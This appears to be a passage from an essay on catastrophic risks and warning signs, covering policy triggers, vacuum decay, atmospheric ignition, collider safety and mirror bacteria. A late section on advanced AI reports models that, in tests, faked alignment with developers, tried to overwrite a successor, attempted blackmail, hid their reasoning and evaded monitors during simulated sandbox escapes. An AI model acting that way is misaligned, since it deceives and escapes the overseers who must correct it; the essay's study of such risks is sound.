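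Disasters have changed policy before. A bill to regulate drugs had been stuck in Congress since 1933 when, in 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people in the United States. The cause was obvious because the victims had all taken the same product. In 1938 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

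A sign can also bring action before any disaster. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two months earlier, governments had signed a general agreement to protect it. In 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible, although scientists were still working out exactly what caused the thinning. The measurements were clear, industry could develop substitutes, and diplomats were already negotiating.

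These cases suggest that an event is most likely to change policy if people can see the harm or danger plainly, agree on its cause, and already have an affordable measure to adopt. There must also be enough time left for the measure to work. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a survivable AI disaster has a 50% chance of happening early enough, people have a 60% chance of identifying its real cause, and governments have a 50% chance of having a workable plan. The chance that the disaster leads to useful action is then 15%. People can prepare a good plan in advance, which might raise the chance of having a workable one to 90% and the total to 27%.

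Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that people ignored past warning signs from AI, so there is little reason to expect a different response to the next one. Anthropic's account of early 2026 supports their argument, since it describes governments shifting their focus towards competitiveness while models approached the company's thresholds.

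The argument that warnings will be ignored until there is a catastrophe is weaker at the end of 2026 than it was at the start. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require developers to publish or maintain plans for managing catastrophic risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), mentions a White House accord that advocates putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, and steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But most of these measures concern plans, reports and inspections, and do not oblige a developer to stop when a model reaches a stated level.

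Yudkowsky and Soares' argument is also stronger against relying on ambiguous signs than against the idea that a disaster could change minds. People may dismiss an estimate of 1.97 and still react to a hundred deaths with an obvious cause. Waiting for such a disaster is risky because the first one AI causes might be too large to survive, or its cause might be as disputed as the estimate.

### Making triggers easier to obey

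Outside judges are the obvious remedy when a company has a stake in whether a trigger has been reached. METR's review shows their value, because it found it plausible that a threshold had been crossed when the company had reported a figure below it. But the judges depended on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

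Independent judges do little about ambiguity, as the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold shows, but a default can help. The famine trigger, for example, counts as reached if the panel fails to vote in time. Similarly, Anthropic recommends that, across the industry, a developer whose model passes a threshold should have to make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, so that doubt counts against the developer. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally in every case.

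Graded steps make the early triggers easier to obey. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups that had to reach a smaller target by the middle of the game were modestly more likely to reach the final target. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and demand less. Renewing pledges at each step could also help. In the online experiment with 750 people, pledges made halfway through predicted what groups eventually gave, but pledges made at the start did not. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore suggest that an early warning should oblige countries to submit new climate commitments. Neither graded steps nor renewed pledges make the last and most demanding step easier to take.

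Governments can discourage rivals from holding back by penalizing them for it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a threshold between 140 and 160, holding back an expensive chip saves a student €0.95 but adds an expected loss of €0.75. A fine of a little over €0.20 per missing chip would be enough to make a selfish student buy it. When the threshold is between 100 and 200, the expected loss is only €0.15, so the fine would have to exceed €0.80. People therefore need stronger enforcement when they know less about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions for this purpose.

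Amodei's November 2026 proposals would give governments some of this power over AI. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. Governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would shape the rules for its own benefit.

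A compulsory wait is useful as a trigger because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins, although somebody would have to define "much stronger". It would also apply to competitors, which removes Anthropic's main reason for dropping its own promise. But Hong and colleagues' results appeared more than six months after the models they tested, so a 90-day wait would end long before a similar trial could produce results. A national law also does not bind other countries, which would be left in much the same position as the students in the game.

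Response plans depend less than prevention does on what other countries do. A country that stores food or vaccines keeps most of the benefit, while one that holds back on preventing a shared danger leaves others to bear part of the harm. Barrett and Dannenberg note that early warnings are useful for adaptation even when they don't lead to cooperation. As a small example, Anthropic's policy says that if its models could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the company plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to one. A government could prepare those measures now and start them when the trigger is reached, without waiting for any rival to agree.

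## When no warning can be expected and only theory is available

A government can keep its measures ready for years, but a trigger will start them only if somebody sees that it has been reached. For vacuum decay and the other risks in the "no warning expected" class, nobody will see that in time. The argument for relying on theory in these cases has three steps:

1. If a catastrophe gives no sign before the point of no return, no trigger can work while action would still help.
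2. People would then see nothing whether or not the catastrophe was coming, so seeing nothing is no evidence either way.
3. If there are no past cases to count, any estimate of the risk has to come from working out whether known causes could produce the catastrophe, and how.

Theory in this sense still uses many observations. Physicists who ask whether a bomb could ignite the air need to know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, which they can measure in a laboratory. But they have no observations of the catastrophe itself or of its approach.

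Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a risk that would give no warning and can be studied only through theory. Fields such as the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, fill all of space, and empty space is a low-energy arrangement of these fields. If an arrangement with even lower energy exists, a small region of space could in principle drop into it, and the new state would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that astronomers could not get a warning by seeing other stars destroyed, because the light from their destruction would reach us at almost the same time as the new state.

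The Standard Model, the well-tested theory of particles and their forces, implies that a lower-energy state exists. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the present state should still last much longer than the age of the universe. Both conclusions assume that the Standard Model holds at energies far above any reached in experiments.

Experts disagree about whether our vacuum could decay at all. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists how likely this is, and 20 replied. The average answer was 45.6%, but the replies fell into three groups. Seven physicists said 70% to 95%, because the Standard Model predicts it. Seven said 10% or less, mostly because they expect the Standard Model to fail at the energies involved. The other six said 50%, and several of them meant that nobody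 can know.

This disagreement hardly affects what people should do about spontaneous decay, since it is extremely unlikely in any period that matters to us and nobody knows how to prevent it. But people can decide whether to do something that might trigger such a catastrophe.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists first had to make such a decision from theory alone, with no warning to expect, when they built the atomic bomb. At very high temperatures, light nuclei can fuse and release energy. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a bomb might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air, and that the heat would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. They could not wait for a warning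 sign, because the first observation would come from the first test, which would kill everyone if Teller was right.

Bethe was sceptical from the start, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a detailed argument in a 1946 report for the Los Alamos National Laboratory. The report came a year after the first test, so it is only a guide to the reasoning the physicists relied on beforehand.

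The calculation compares how fast hot air gains energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy when fast electrons radiate light, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can sustain itself and spread if the gains exceed the losses at some temperature, but it dies out if the losses are greater at every temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for example, that each reaction released the maximum possible energy and that all the energy stayed where it was produced. They also considered steam from the oceans, which would add hydrogen to the air. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin became uncomfortably narrow at the highest ones.

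They had a further argument in case that one failed. To start a self-sustaining reaction, a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. In a region of hot air that big, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the escaping light, which would stop the reaction.

Even so, the report ends by leaving open a "distant probability" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way, and calls for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. It adds that a reaction confined to a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

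Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since the first, including one about 2,500 times as powerful, and none has ignited the atmosphere. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has. The people who had to decide about the first test had neither this calculation nor the record of later explosions.

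### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle accelerators raised similar fears. Critics worried that a collision at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States, and later at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, might set off vacuum decay or create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They also feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange matter" that could turn ordinary matter into more of itself.

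Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined these possibilities before RHIC started up. Theory strongly suggested that vacuum decay would need much higher concentrations of energy than RHIC could reach, but they found it hard to put a firm limit on the risk from theory alone. They therefore also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with other matter for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for us to have felt the effects. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. If none of the natural collisions caused vacuum decay, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about:

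2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) applies the same reasoning to the LHC. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth, and about 10³¹ in the universe as a whole.

The Moon has survived constant cosmic-ray collisions, but people need theory to judge whether those collisions are similar enough to a collider's to count as evidence of safety. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies off at great speed and may break up before it does any harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave slow debris, which might be more dangerous. The Moon's survival is therefore weaker evidence about the risk from strangelets in colliders than it seems.

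Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered collisions in open space, where some debris would be slow. New stars would eventually absorb any strangelets and be destroyed, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. But a strangelet might decay before it reached a star and still live long enough to do damage on Earth. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such loopholes. Dar and colleagues concede that someone can always invent a special hypothesis that defeats a safety argument.

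For this reason, Jaffe and colleagues did not regard the cosmic-ray evidence on strangelets as central and relied mainly on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, including having a negative charge, and they thought each unlikely.

The cosmic-ray argument also has to allow for the fact that nobody can observe their own destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom found a way around this for vacuum decay. Suppose decay destroys regions of space at random, with an average wait of τ. The chance that a region survives until time t is then e^(−t/τ), so the share of observers who live on planets formed at time t is proportional to:

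(rate of planet formation at t) × e^(−t/τ)

If τ, the average time before a catastrophe destroys a region, is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a region would be only 1.7% as likely to survive that long as to survive 5 billion years. By comparing the Earth's age with estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year because, on their assumptions, natural collisions outnumber comparable accelerator collisions by at least a thousand to one.

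Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a serious error in the first version of their paper, which applied this reasoning to every kind of planet-destroying catastrophe. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so the date of the Earth's formation cannot show how often asteroids destroy planets. But vacuum decay would destroy the region of space where a planet might later have formed. In the revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

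Kent also objected that the thousand-to-one ratio could be as low as ten to one on more cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. Kent did not find 10⁻¹² reassuringly small either, given that the lives of six billion people and all future generations were at stake.

Evidence from cosmic rays has another limit. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) calculates that setting off vacuum decay would take about 1,000 Higgs bosons overlapping in one tiny region. Their total energy could be as little as 500 joules, roughly what it takes to lift a 50-kilogram person by one metre. Collisions between two particles almost never produce such an orderly arrangement, however energetic they are, so cosmic rays are safe. But nature has never brought enough particles together in this way, so cosmic rays provide no evidence about a future machine that could.

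Such a machine is far beyond present technology, and Stone and colleagues stress that their survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders. They asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could cause vacuum decay, if decay is possible. Eleven of the 20 physicists said there was no chance, and four of those argued that otherwise it would already have happened naturally. Strumia's result weakens that argument. Five others put the chance at 90% or more, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything physics allows.

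### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of scientists used theory to warn about mirror bacteria, which did not exist. Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Immune systems, predators and many drugs work by recognising the shapes of molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore cause fatal infections and spread through the environment with little to stop it. One reason for doubt is that it would struggle to find food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* replies that the bacteria might multiply even on scarce food because they would have no predators, and that someone could engineer them to digest ordinary nutrients.

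Once mirror bacteria had escaped, it would probably be too late to stop them. Hanks, writing for the news site The Debrief, quotes the scientists' technical report on one possible countermeasure, mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. These viruses might reduce the bacteria's numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because there are few reliable early warning signs and the first successful experiment might itself be the point of no return.

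In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, signatories say research to develop mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence emerges that the risks are acceptable. Researchers would then need evidence of safety before they start, rather than continuing until evidence of danger appears, as is usual. Some of the scientists behind the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it.

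This rule is easier to accept because stopping gives up little. The scientists see few benefits in mirror bacteria, and they want research on mirror molecules for medicines to continue. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small probability of catastrophe justifies giving up something of such low value, so the decision doesn't require a precise estimate.

Meetings on mirror life have since taken place in Paris and Manchester, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop in the United States. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, and promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. They think secrecy would be impossible to maintain and would encourage a race.

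It is less clear whether anyone is still trying to build a mirror organism. According to The Biologist, the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is actively pursuing mirror bacteria, but Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a living mirror cell. There is probably still time to agree on rules, because the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think mirror life is more than ten years away.

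### When the theory is wrong

If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for mistakes:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe if it is (both figures are invented):

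| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A lower calculated probability would hardly reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw stayed the same, replacing one in a billion with such a number would still leave a total of about one in ten million.

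A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps and put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

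Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin relied on an incomplete theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His physics was sound for the time, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which helps to keep the planet hot. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

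Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics involved, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. These experts knew that lives were at stake and still overlooked a reaction. The same kind of mistake could have invalidated the calculation about igniting the atmosphere.

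The best protection is to have several independent arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes at the LHC for this. Several theories predict that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got trapped in the Earth. A stable, neutral black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

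If three such arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But if there was also a one in a thousand chance that they shared a mistaken assumption, the chance would rise to about one in a thousand. Arguments that rest on different evidence are therefore worth looking for, even if each is weaker than the best one available.

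Critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any plausible mechanism, holding the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. The reply is good, but it shows that the formula still relies on theory to identify which actions to worry about.

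A harder problem is that P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is mostly guesswork. In the example it was one in ten thousand. If it were one in a million, the total would fall from one in ten million to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues' own example uses one in a thousand and gives a total of about one in a million. The formula is correct, but it shows only that this number matters. Someone still has to find a reason to think that catastrophe would be unlikely if the argument were flawed.

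### The dispute over advanced AI

Physicists agree that vacuum decay would arrive unannounced. AI researchers disagree about whether a dangerous system would show itself in time.

Some argue that a capable system could hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. People would then have to control it on the first attempt, because they could not learn from failure and try again. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people a last-minute chance to shut it down. Weaker systems might not give a clear warning either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

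They also doubt that developers learn much from the failures they do see. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

Other researchers expect dangerous behaviour to appear gradually. Deceiving people is a skill, and a system that is bad at it should get caught before a later one becomes good at it. Developers can run the same model thousands of times, including in situations designed to tempt it, which should make deception hard to sustain. They can then correct what they find before the next model has more power to do harm.

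Existing evidence partly supports this second view. Yudkowsky and Soares list models that pretended to share their developers' goals, tried to overwrite a successor, or attempted blackmail in tests. They cite these cases to show how little people reacted, but the cases also show that researchers have caught some bad behaviour while the systems were still too weak to do much damage.

The disagreement depends on two quantities. Let q be the chance that developers catch a dangerous tendency in any one generation of models, and n the number of generations that have it before one becomes too powerful to stop. If the generations are independent, the chance of getting no warning is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses invented values:

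| Chance of catching it in each generation | One generation | Five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 17% |
| 3% | 97% | 86% |

Those who expect no warning think n is small because progress is fast, or q is small because capable models hide their tendencies well, while those who expect gradual failures think both are larger. The real chance of no warning is probably higher than the formula suggests, because generations are unlikely to be independent. Whatever hides a tendency in one model may hide it in the next.

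Recent evidence suggests that q may be falling. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor more often if it had access only to their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

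These results show that models are becoming more able to hide things, but not that they would do so unprompted, because the researchers had told them to. The institute could still measure the decline, so the ability to hide things is itself a useful indicator. Developers can track it by giving a model a harmless secret task and counting how often their monitors catch it.

How much a clean test result should reassure us depends on the share of dangerous models the test catches. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that the test never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 1.1% if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, but only to 8.2% if it catches 20%. A model that is really trying to hide something may also be harder to catch than one that was only told to hide something.

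Theory could settle whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but it cannot yet settle whether an advanced AI system is safe. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which reactions to look for and how energy leaves hot air. No comparable theory predicts what aims a model will acquire in training, so any argument that an advanced system is safe currently has a large chance of being unsound. Until a better theory exists, it makes sense to keep triggers for the warning signs that do appear, while treating their absence as weak evidence of safety.

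### Is theory really the only option?

People do not always need a theory of a particular catastrophe to protect themselves against it. Four other approaches also work without a warning sign, although each still depends on theory to some extent:

| Approach | What people still need to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| General resilience, such as stored food | Which supplies might be cut off | The catastrophe kills people in some other way |
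| Refuges | What to keep out, and for how long | The danger is already inside, or nothing can keep it out |
| Giving up an activity | Which activity is dangerous | The danger is natural, or somebody else carries on |
| Small-scale analogues | Why the small version resembles the large one | The danger appears only at full scale |

General resilience requires the least theory, because people can store food without knowing which disaster is coming. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that some people already have several years of food or live without outside contact for months at a time.

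Resilience is also the main protection against dangers that nobody has thought of. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "unseen risk" for harm that a small group could cause without knowing it was possible, most plausibly with a new technology. By definition, nobody has a theory of such a risk. Regular searches for new dangers can reveal some of these risks, but resilience helps even with those that the searches miss.

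A refuge would not protect anyone from vacuum decay, and designing one for other catastrophes takes more theory than it seems to. A refuge that people enter only after a warning is useless against a catastrophe that gives none, so some people have to live there all the time. Suppose the residents change every six months and each new group first spends three months in quarantine. This would keep out a disease whose symptoms always appear within three months, but not one that took four, so somebody has to work out how long the incubation period could be.

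Giving up an activity is the surest protection against a catastrophe that only people can cause, as with mirror bacteria. Baum describes another case where waiting for a warning would be hopeless. In 1974, astronomers sent a radio message from Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, to a group of stars 25,000 light years away. If anyone there is hostile, we could not find out from a reply for about 50,000 years, so people have to decide whether to send such messages by thinking about who might receive them.

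Abstaining from a technology can also cause serious harm, so it is not automatically the safer choice. Baum considers a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were struggling with the first disaster. But if people reject the technology, they have to live with whatever warming it would have prevented. They have to use theory to compare the two dangers.

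Small-scale analogues let people observe something like the catastrophe without causing it. Of the 11 physicists who suggested research on whether technology could trigger vacuum decay, four proposed studying small transitions, for example in liquid helium. *Probing False Vacuum Decay and Bubble Nucleation in a Rydberg Atom Array* (2025) and *Resonant false vacuum decay in two dimensions on a 4000-qubit quantum annealer* (2026) studied similar processes. Such experiments can test the mathematics of how bubbles form and grow, but they cannot show whether our own vacuum has a lower state to fall into, because that depends on the Higgs field.

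Weaker AI models are analogues of stronger ones in the same way. Developers can safely observe the weaker models, but they need a theory to predict which lessons will still apply to a system that is better at hiding.

### Finding signs that nobody had looked for

Theory can also make a warning possible where people expected none, by showing them what to measure. The Standard Model links the fate of the universe to the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, because a heavier top quark makes the vacuum less stable. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, the vacuum is completely stable only if this mass is below about 171.5 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses), with an uncertainty of 0.4 GeV. Some measurements are too close to that limit to settle the question, while another estimate is well above it. A better measurement could show whether the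 vacuum can decay, but not when it would.

Mirror life is a more practical example. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a test proposed by researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham, who would add fluorescent dyes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists as it travels. Because a mirror cell would have the opposite handedness to an ordinary cell, its light should twist in the opposite direction. Researchers can therefore develop the test on ordinary cells, without creating a mirror organism.

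They have not yet tried the test, but they plan to start with ordinary cells and suggest using several dyes together to reduce false alarms. Even a reliable test might not give usable warning in the wild, because mirror bacteria could already be too widespread to stop by the time the first one was found. The test would be more useful inside a laboratory, where it might detect a mirror cell before the cell escaped.
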